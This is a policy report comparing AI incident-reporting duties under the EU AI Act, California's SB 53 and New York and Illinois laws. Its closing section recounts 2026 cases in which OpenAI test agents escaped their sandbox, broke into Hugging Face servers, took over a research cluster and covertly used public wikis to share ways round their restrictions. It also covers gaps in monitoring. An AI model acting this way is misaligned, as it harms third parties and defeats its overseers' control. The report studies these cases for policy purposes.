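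A market surveillance authority has seven days from receiving a report to take appropriate measures, which can include a recall. It must also follow the notification procedures in the EU's general law on product surveillance, which use a rapid alert system for dangerous products through which other member states can learn of the problem. Article 73 contains no separate duty to warn everyone else who uses the system, so whether they are warned depends largely on the authority's decision.

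The Omnibus created the exception for systems that the AI Office supervises. It made the Office solely responsible for systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities still supervise some systems in the first group, including those related to regulated products such as medical devices and those used in critical infrastructure or the administration of justice.

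Sending these reports to the AI Office spares a large developer from dealing with 27 countries, but the country where the harm happened may not be told. Suppose a US developer with a legal representative in Ireland sells its own system for ranking emergency calls, and the system underestimates the urgency of a call in Poland. The AI Office must pass the report to the Irish authority. The amendment does not require it to tell the Polish authority, although a general duty to cooperate may lead officials to do so.

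Article 55, by contrast, does not require the AI Office to forward the reports it receives. The developer informs national authorities "as appropriate".

National bodies that protect fundamental rights can request documents from a market surveillance authority, which must provide them without undue delay if the body needs them for its work. A national authority with good reason to suspect a breach by a company that the AI Office supervises can ask the Office to look into it. The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act.

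### What stays secret

Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who helps apply the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn in their work. The European Commission's *Recital 167* lists the interests to be protected, including trade secrets, intellectual property, public and national security, and the integrity of criminal and administrative proceedings. Article 55 applies the same rule to information from model providers, explicitly including trade secrets.

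The rule has several exceptions:

- Authorities may still exchange information with each other and issue warnings, including across borders.
- People must still give any information that national criminal law requires.
- The Commission and member states may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under an agreement that protects it adequately.
- Trade-secret protection gives way in the cases set out in EU trade-secrets law, such as a disclosure that reveals wrongdoing in the public interest.

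Another safeguard restricts disclosure when police, border or asylum authorities use certain high-risk systems and disclosure would endanger public or national security. Before disclosing the information, an authority must consult both the authority that supplied it and the body using the system.

A confidential report can therefore lead to a public warning, but the report does not become public automatically. The Code has no provision for publishing incident reports, but it commits signatories to publishing summaries of their Model Reports where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Signatories may remove sensitive commercial information from these summaries. The AI Office must publish its decisions on breaches by the companies whose AI systems it supervises, including the companies' names and any penalties, while protecting confidential information.

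Developers have less freedom to withhold information from the AI Office itself. The Code lets them redact from an incident report only what other EU law requires them to redact, so commercial value alone does not justify a redaction. Disputes are still likely. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) identifies trade-secrecy claims as a challenge for enforcing the Act.

### What applies in December 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. In October it sent its first requests for information to providers of the most advanced models. Constantin reports that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

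The Commission can fine a model provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent breach, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

The same ceiling applies to breaches of most duties concerning high-risk systems. For misleading information, the ceiling is €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. Member states make the detailed rules on penalties. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can apply the 3% ceiling to a breach of any applicable provision, including a failure to report. It can also impose daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that, for example, refuses to answer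 a formal request or carry out a corrective order.

It is less clear when Article 73 starts to apply. The Omnibus postponed the main rules on high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III and does not mention Chapter IX, which contains Article 73. On a literal reading, Article 73 has therefore applied since 2 August 2026.

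But Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III. Until those rules apply, it is hard to see who would have to report. Article 111(2), which was also amended, supports this reading because it exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The Omnibus therefore probably delays Article 73 in practice, even though it does not formally postpone it.

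The exemption could outlast the delay, because a company that sells a high-risk system in early 2027 and does not change its design may never have to report an incident under Article 73. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. The Omnibus also moved AI in machinery out of the Act's main high-risk rules. The Commission must add corresponding requirements to machinery law by 2 August 2028, including ones that reflect Article 73.

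### The prescription error under EU law

Suppose that in March 2029, when the postponed rules apply, a hospital in Lyon is using the prescription tool that confuses micrograms with milligrams. A software company in Munich put the tool on the market after those rules began to apply. The tool's model comes from a Californian developer whose legal representative is in Dublin. On 1 March, a patient receives a thousandfold overdose and needs intensive care, which is serious harm to health under point (a).

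Article 26 requires the hospital, as the deployer, to inform the software company immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. Where the software company sends its own report depends on what kind of product the tool is and who built it. Software that drafts doses may well be a medical device. In that case, Article 73 covers only infringements of fundamental-rights obligations, and the company reports the injury under medical-device law.

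The table compares this with a different tool, one that ranks emergency patients by urgency and is not a medical device.

| Tool | Who reports the injury, and to whom | Who hears next under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription tool that is a medical device | Software company to the French medical-device authority, under device law | Nobody, unless the incident also infringes fundamental-rights obligations |
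| Emergency-ranking tool from the software company | Software company to the French market surveillance authority, within 15 days | The Commission, immediately |
| Emergency-ranking tool from the model developer | Model developer to the AI Office, within 15 days | The Irish market surveillance authority, promptly |

In all three cases the developer also has a duty under Article 55, because its model was involved. Suppose the software company traces the error to the model and tells the developer on 10 March. Under the Code, the developer's initial report must reach the AI Office by 25 March. If the problem is still unresolved, an interim report is due by 22 April and another by 20 May. If the developer resolves it on 1 June, the final report is due by 31 July. If the patient had died, the initial report would have been due by 20 March. If the developer also made the emergency-ranking tool,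 it would have to report the same injury to the AI Office under both articles.

The patient's family can complain to a market surveillance authority if they believe someone has broken the Act, but they would first have to find out that the hospital used AI. If a pharmacist had caught the dose in time, neither the software company nor the developer would have had to file an incident report.

If the same overdose happened in December 2026, the developer would still have to report it to the AI Office. Device law would still apply if the tool were a medical device. Otherwise, the software company would probably not have to report the overdose under the AI Act.

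## California, New York and Illinois: reports to state governments

California's law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), deals with rarer and larger dangers than the overdose in Lyon, such as help with building weapons or a model that escapes its developer's control. The developer would probably not have to report a case like Lyon's to the state. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, and it took effect in 2026. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws. According to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), lawmakers estimate that the three states have about 20% of the US population but 40% of the country's AI market, which would make their shared rules a national standard in practice.

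### What California counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which it defines as those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. That is ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A frontier developer whose corporate group had revenues above $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties.

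The statute, which the document archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
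4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic risk" has its own definition. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

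- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and a fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

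The Los Angeles overdose fits none of the four categories, because it injures one patient and the model has misread a unit rather than escaped anyone's control. The theft of a model's weights is reportable under the rule on weights only if someone dies or is injured, whereas the EU's Code of Practice requires a report within five days. The amount of harm that must follow from a catastrophic risk is also unclear. The natural reading is more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, but a lawyer could argue that any harm counts if the event could have been that large.

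Only the rule on deception requires a report before anyone comes to harm, and it sets several conditions. A break-in by an AI agent that injures nobody and does modest damage will be reportable only if the agent deceived its own developer in the way the rule describes. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* reported that advocates of tighter regulation called for a lower threshold after several such break-ins in 2026.

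From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the statute's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine who must report. The annual review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which determines what they must report.

### Four facts within 15 days

Reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters. Its cybersecurity centre runs an online portal where developers and members of the public can report confidentially, described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. A report contains four items:

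- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a short and plain statement describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

This list is shorter than the one in the EU's Code. A company does not have to report the harm, who suffered it, how the company responded or the name of the model, although it may include these details in its description.

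A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it finds that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an authority suited to the danger, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. This urgent warning need not go to Cal OES, which makes sense when the police can act sooner.

SB 53's 24-hour rule applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident. If a developer discovers a flaw that is likely to kill someone tomorrow, but nobody has yet been harmed and the model has not deceived anyone, the law does not require a warning, although other laws might.

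A company that learns more after filing may amend its report but does not have to. Cal OES may therefore never learn the cause of an incident, whereas signatories to the EU's Code must file a final report with a root-cause analysis. Cal OES must review reports from developers but "may" review those from the public, so the law does not guarantee that anyone will read a report from a doctor or an independent researcher.

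### Quarterly summaries of risk inside the company

Developers often use a model internally before releasing it, but SB 53 requires a public transparency report only at release. Before then, large frontier developers must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. They do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and communicate to Cal OES in writing. The assessments should cover the risk that a model circumvents oversight, because each developer's published safety framework must explain how it assesses and manages that risk.

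The summary requirement is the part of SB 53 closest to an early-warning system, because a summary can describe a hazard that has not yet caused an incident. But Cal OES receives only the company's summary, not the full assessment, and the statute does not list what a summary must contain.

Cal OES must limit access to the documents to staff with a specific need to know, and protect them from unauthorised access. One reason for the restriction is that a detailed account of how a model might evade its controls could help an attacker. But the restriction also means that few people in the state government can compare different companies' summaries.

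### Who else may see a report

Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code governs most onward sharing. It sets the same rules for incident reports and employees' reports but has no equivalent provision for the internal-use summaries.

| Document | Who receives it first | Where the state may send it | What the public can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report | Cal OES | Legislature, Governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | Anonymised, combined information in a yearly report |
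| Summary of risk from internal use | Cal OES staff with a need to know | No express provision | No express provision |
| Employee's report under SB 53 | Attorney General, a federal authority or someone inside the company | Same as for incident reports | Anonymised, combined information in a separate yearly report |

The Attorney General or Cal OES decides whether to share a report. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" any risks related to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. These risks do not bar them from sharing, and a serious enough danger could outweigh all of them. But the section does not require either office to share a report and sets no deadline for doing so. In the EU, by contrast, a national authority that receives a serious-incident report under Article 73 must notify the Commission immediately.

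The list of recipients omits other states, foreign governments, local authorities, companies that use the model and the people it may have harmed. If a report showed that a model could disable water-treatment plants, Cal OES could tell the state agency responsible for water. It would then be up to that agency to warn the plants.

Members of the public cannot use the California Public Records Act to obtain any of the three kinds of document. The Legislature's stated reason is that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That reason is persuasive while a flaw remains unfixed, but the exemption covers whole reports and never expires, so it also protects reports about flaws that the company repaired long ago.

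From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report for the Legislature and the Governor with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. There are so few frontier developers that even a short description of an incident could identify the company. Cal OES may therefore be able to publish little more than totals, from which other developers would not learn what to look for.

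SB 53 also allows companies to report to the federal government instead, if Cal OES designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer that declares its intent to follow the designated standard complies with California's reporting section by meeting that standard. The standard does not have to require reports to California, so the state could lose its direct source of information. California could still take enforcement action, because a developer that breaks the federal standard after making the declaration also violates SB 53. Federal guidance that was otherwise voluntary would therefore become binding on that developer.

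### Reports from employees

Suppose a safety evaluator at a large developer learns that managers have decided not to report a critical safety incident. SB 53 protects the evaluator for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The evaluator needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The company may not retaliate or use a contract to prevent the disclosure.

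These rules protect "covered employees", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A sales engineer who overhears a discussion of such a risk is not covered, though California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations. An earlier version of the bill also protected contractors, according to a July 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The list of people to whom a covered employee may safely report omits Cal OES, even though Cal OES receives the company's own incident reports.

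Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company gives the person who reported a monthly update on its investigation, and shares reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses a director or officer of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person.

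An employee who sues over retaliation must show that reporting was probably a contributing factor in the company's action. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way for legitimate, independent reasons. Courts can order a company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and can award reasonable attorney's fees to an employee who wins.

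These provisions protect people from punishment for reporting, but an engineer could still be punished for a mistake that the report reveals. Europe's "just culture" rules in aviation would often prevent that.

### Penalties

A large frontier developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same maximum applies if it omits a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own published safety framework. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, $1 million is 0.005% of revenue, whereas the EU can fine model providers up to 3%. The law also requires smaller frontier developers to report incidents, but its penalty clause applies only to large ones.

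Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, so California, like US aviation, separates the office that receives companies' reports from the office that punishes the companies. California's separation is much weaker because SB 53 expressly lets the Attorney General handle incident reports and contains no safe harbour for a company that files one.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and the final version on 27 March 2026. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals and replaces the original provisions, so many early summaries of the law are out of date. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. Its definitions and thresholds closely follow those of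 the California and New York laws, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| When the period starts | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has | The developer identifies the incident |
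| Receiving body | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
| Start of the reporting duty | 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |

The New York statute, as reproduced in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, includes the words "reasonable belief", so a company cannot delay its report by postponing a formal finding. California's law does not define "discovering", so a company there could argue that it discovered an incident only when its investigation ended.

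The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but many of its duties begin a year later. The table's date for incident reporting comes from National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Like California, Illinois has a 24-hour limit for reporting incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

New York copied California's requirement for confidential summaries of risk from internal use, but not its whistleblower rules. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, earlier drafts included whistleblower protections. The final law covers models developed or operated in New York and charges large developers fees to fund oversight.

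Illinois requires large developers to have anonymous internal reporting channels and prohibits retaliation. It is the first state to require annual independent audits of these companies, starting in 2028. National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says that the auditors assess whether the company is substantially complying with the Act and examine its internal controls. An audit could uncover an incident that the company should have reported. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

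### One event under all three laws

Suppose that in March 2028 a large developer in San Francisco is using an AI agent internally, and that the same model also runs in New York. The agent evades its controls, gets into the computers of a Chicago hospital and switches off a patient's infusion pump. The patient is injured but recovers. The developer cuts off the agent's access, so no danger remains.

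At 9 a.m. on 6 March, the developer's engineers find logs that make it reasonable to believe their agent was responsible. They confirm it at 3 p.m. on 8 March. The event is a critical safety incident because loss of control of a frontier model has caused bodily injury.

| Recipient | Latest time if the period starts with the logs | Latest time if it starts with confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | 9 a.m. on 9 March | Does not apply, because the logs already support a reasonable belief |
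| Illinois's emergency agency and Attorney General | 9 a.m. on 9 March | 3 p.m. on 11 March |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | 21 March | 23 March |

A cautious company would use the earlier dates and send much the same account to all four offices. It would also tell California that the incident was associated with internal use.

California and New York also receive reports, even though the patient is in Chicago. California's SB 53 covers any critical safety incident involving one of the developer's frontier models, wherever the harm occurs. It does not require the developer to tell the hospital.

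If the agent still had access to other infusion pumps on 6 March, California's law would require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, possibly the Chicago police, within 24 hours. The developer would also have to notify the two Illinois offices within 24 hours.

### What industry objected to

Companies have opposed incident reporting in California more strongly than some other kinds of AI regulation. In 2025 Senator Jerry McNerney proposed SB 833, a bill on AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. It would have required human oversight when state agencies used AI to run these systems, and it also contained an incident-reporting system. TechNet, a technology industry group, led the opposition, which included the California Chamber of Commerce. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025) records four main objections to the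 reporting provisions:

- Reports would contain trade secrets and other confidential data, and nobody could be sure that the state would keep them safe from criminals or foreign adversaries.
- The state could publish individual events on a website before anyone had established the facts.
- The reporting period would start when a company knew "or should have known" of an event, which could make companies liable for problems they could not detect.
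- Strict deadlines would make companies concentrate on paperwork while they were still trying to diagnose and fix the problem.

McNerney agreed to remove incident reporting from the bill, partly because it might conflict with related bills. The committee concluded that this appeared to resolve the opponents' main concern, but still listed them as opposed. Human oversight stayed in the bill.

SB 53 avoids several of these objections. Its reports are confidential, its yearly report is anonymised, and its 15-day period starts when a developer discovers an incident. The state must still protect what it collects, and the first objection is still fair for the summaries of internal use, which could describe weaknesses in unreleased models. New York's "reasonable belief" standard is closer to the wording TechNet disliked. But it depends on facts the developer has learned, not on what it should have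 noticed, so it does not penalise a company for a fault it could not have detected.

SB 53 was a compromise. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a means of shutting models down. To answer opponents of SB 53, legislators dropped its requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to a later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Within the industry, Anthropic supported the Illinois law, while TechNet objected to its audits.

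### The November 2026 recommendations

The break-ins by AI agents led Newsom to reconsider how much companies should have to report. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, asked officials to recommend amendments to the state's AI safety laws. One amendment would extend the definition of a critical safety incident to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported.

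The result was *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the state's Government Operations Agency developed with Cal OES and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced it on 18 November. The main changes to reporting, according to CalMatters, would be:

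| Subject | SB 53 now | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for a critical safety incident | 15 days | 48 hours |
| Events that companies must report | Four narrow categories | A wider range of safety incidents |
| Whistleblower protection | Covered employees | Also contractors and former employees |
| Automated AI development | No specific disclosure | Companies disclose how much computing power they use for it |

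The report also proposes that the state set baseline safety standards and license auditors. Under the proposal, the state could order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous system and limit the use of AI to design more capable AI.

A 48-hour deadline would make California the fastest of the three states. In the infusion-pump case, Cal OES would receive the report by 9 a.m. on 8 March if the period started with the logs, before the engineers had confirmed the cause. The Frontier Model Forum's warning about unreliable early reports applies here, but California asks for only four facts, and a company that has detected an incident should know most of them within two days. Explaining why the event qualifies is the difficult part. The state could accept a provisional explanation and make the amended report compulsory.

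The wording of the wider definition may matter more than the deadline. If "loss of control" no longer had to cause an injury, an agent's break-in at another company would be reportable even if it did no lasting damage. Legislators would still have to decide whether to require reports of agents that leave a test environment but reach no outside computer, and of attempts that a developer's safeguards stop. Including these near misses would give the state earlier warnings but also many more reports to read.

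Cal OES would need a way to identify urgent reports. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, Singer and colleagues (2026) list how to sort incident information among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. They also conclude that California must ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. One of the report's writers has since joined Cal OES and another has joined Anthropic.

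None of the recommendations is law. Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December 2026. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly to put "full incident reporting" into law. The state's Attorney General has sued OpenAI over its agents' attacks. Anthropic welcomed the report for advancing the debate on independent evaluation.

### Where federal pre-emption stands

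Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a law that overrides the three states' reporting rules.

President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation in December 2025, days before Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act, National Law Review reported. An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute, so California's duty to report remains in force and New York's is due to begin on 1 January 2027. New York's law covers only models developed or operated in the state, which may help it withstand a legal challenge, according to MultiState.

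A future federal law could instead build on the state laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers events up to June 2026, found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while more modest ones, close to what companies already did, had passed. It suggests the laws that passed could serve as a blueprint. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, has won a seat in Congress and pledged to introduce AI safety legislation there.

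The effect on reporting would depend on the form of the federal law. If Congress pre-empted state reporting without creating a federal duty, neither the states nor the federal government would have a general right to be told about these incidents. If Congress created an equivalent duty and left state law in place, California could designate the federal rule under SB 53. Developers would then file one report, with the federal government, and California's Attorney General could still sue those that did not.

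## The agent incidents of 2026: who was told, and when

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. In September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had also spent weeks posting on a German website, DSEwiki. OpenAI had not disclosed this activity. Anthropic found smaller cases in its own tests. Nobody is known to have been hurt, so the cases don't fit easily into laws that mostly require reports only after serious harm.

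### The two OpenAI cases

DSEwiki is a site for German-speaking programmers that anyone can edit, and it had received about 20 edits in ten years. OpenAI's agents were working on timed research tasks and used the wiki to pass each other answers and advice on getting round their restrictions. The Brussels Times reported that they had permission to read the site but not to post on it. According to tbreak (2026), they first tried to edit German-language wikis on 11 May and first succeeded on 24 May. A timeline in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) shows about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June and a last burst on 1 and 2 July. Four researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published them on 4 September.

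Sources disagree on the number of edits, partly because they count different sites. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) gives roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki and 18,000 across all the sites the researchers examined. Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026) puts all 18,000 on DSEwiki. ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper, reported 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. SiliconANGLE's total comes from more than 3,700 account names, so ABC Color's lower figure may leave out accounts that were harder to attribute to agents. The number of agents is also uncertain, because one agent could have used several names.

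Within days of the first report, researchers had found traces of the activity on twelve more websites, from before and after the dates first published, according to Fortune (2026).

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off. During the test, agents escaped the test environment and went looking for the test's answers. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. It had also told law enforcement, according to Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox*.

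| Case | Event | What OpenAI knew | Notice to victims | Notice to authorities | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSEwiki | First attempted edit 11 May; first success 24 May; last known edits 2 July | Visits to the wiki from OpenAI's network began on 21 June; date when managers learned of the activity unknown | Unknown | European Commission: date unknown, receipt confirmed 7 September. California: unknown | Researchers, 4 September; OpenAI, 5 September |
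| Hugging Face | Break-in 11–13 July | Early signs in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July; link to Hugging Face found 20 July | 20 July | Law enforcement: by 16 July, from Hugging Face. European Commission: probably 20 or 21 July. California: unknown | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July; full report and outside review, 26 August |

The Commission has not published the date it learned of the Hugging Face attack. One of its officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told the Commission about their incidents before these became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, and it announced this the next day, so if the official was right, OpenAI told the Commission on one of those two days.

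### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI had signs of trouble more than six weeks before the break-in. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives this sequence:

- **Late May:** an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board inside one of OpenAI's own software services, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using the message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop.
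- **5 July:** after the agents' activity had crashed the service, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

The people who responded on 27 June knew about the message board, but according to OpenAI the leaders of the response on 5 July did not. The warning had reached people in the company who lacked the authority or the context to act on it. OpenAI accepted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that weak escalation had contributed to the incident and that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. It is now writing rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a test.

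An external reporting duty might not have helped. OpenAI has signed the EU's Code of Practice. If the compromise of its own service on 5 July counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, its report was due on 10 July, the day before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. But the AI Office could not yet enforce the rules, and neither the AI Act nor the Code would have required the Office to warn Hugging Face. Nobody yet knew that Hugging Face was a target.

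OpenAI argues that better monitoring would have caught the agents. It had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. However, it has since tuned its monitors with the incident in mind, which may make that estimate too optimistic. Küsters is more sceptical in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, because a warning sign that appears across millions of test runs produces too many alerts for people to check. The alerts OpenAI's staff received came from ordinary monitoring of its computers and networks.

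The first person to notice a problem at DSEwiki was its volunteer moderator, who saw what looked like spam on 2 June and spent tens of hours deleting pages by hand, every evening for six weeks (Business Today, 2026). Someone using OpenAI's network in San Francisco began browsing the wiki on 21 June, and the editing stopped the next day, apart from the burst in July. The researchers concluded that OpenAI's employees had probably discovered the agents and shut them down. If so, OpenAI detected the problem within about a month of the first successful edit but took another 11 weeks to acknowledge it publicly.

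### How OpenAI explained its silence

In its 5 September statement, OpenAI did not give the date when it learned about the wiki. It explained that it had classed the agents' behaviour as research: "Historically, we have treated misalignment largely as a research question". Misalignment means a model acting against its developer's intentions, and OpenAI normally describes examples in the technical documents that accompany its models. The Hugging Face attack breached the security of two companies, so OpenAI handled it through the process for security incidents and disclosed it within a day of making the connection.

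OpenAI added that the industry had no standard for reporting misalignment that shows up in training or testing, and promised to publish its own framework within weeks. It was partly right, since the EU's definition of a serious incident depends on harm, and nobody has shown that the wiki posts caused much. But OpenAI did not need a standard to tell the wiki's owners or to answer a direct question. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said it refused to answer (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*).

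Reuters, as quoted by Willison, gave a less favourable account. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face attack. Four people said that attempts to widen the investigation had met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. That denial covers only the lawyers, and the sources are anonymous, so the reasons for the delay remain disputed.

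The outside review of the Hugging Face attack cannot settle the question. OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who spent six days in total at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers events from 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the first signs in May and the agents' takeover of an OpenAI research cluster on 19 July. The reviewers studied the agents' behaviour, and their remit did not include how OpenAI handled its own investigation.

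The reviewers wrote that they had noted every other OpenAI redaction that was important to their conclusions. But OpenAI set the terms, whereas an accident investigator such as the NTSB does not need an airline's permission to examine a crash. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR depend on the company's goodwill for future access.

### Notice to the victims

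OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents on 20 July, the day it found the connection. Three days earlier, OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, had asked whether the attack had affected its data. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. They contacted Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials and that OpenAI's server name appeared in its own investigation. Each company held part of the evidence, and no agency had combined it.

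OpenAI notified other affected parties later. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 28 July, in updates to its first public account, that agents had used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services, and that it was notifying the owners of affected services directly. On 25 September it announced that it had notified dozens of third parties about its models' activity during training and testing, MeriTalk reported. They included governments, universities and public agencies. Newspapers named the US Departments of Commerce and Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission among those affected.

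OpenAI chose the criteria for these notices. It contacts an organisation if a model may have bypassed the organisation's security controls or made its service less available, or if misaligned behaviour negatively affected its site. The last category includes what OpenAI calls "agent spam", posts that alter a site and have to be cleaned up, such as those on public wikis. OpenAI generally does not name the organisations it notifies, and lets them decide whether to go public.

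This protects organisations that may still have a weakness to fix, but it also means outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI told everyone it should have, or how long each notice took. Nobody has confirmed that DSEwiki's moderator received a notice. When Reuters contacted the owners of some of the other sites, none replied. The owner of a dormant website may be impossible to reach, which is one argument for telling a public body as well.

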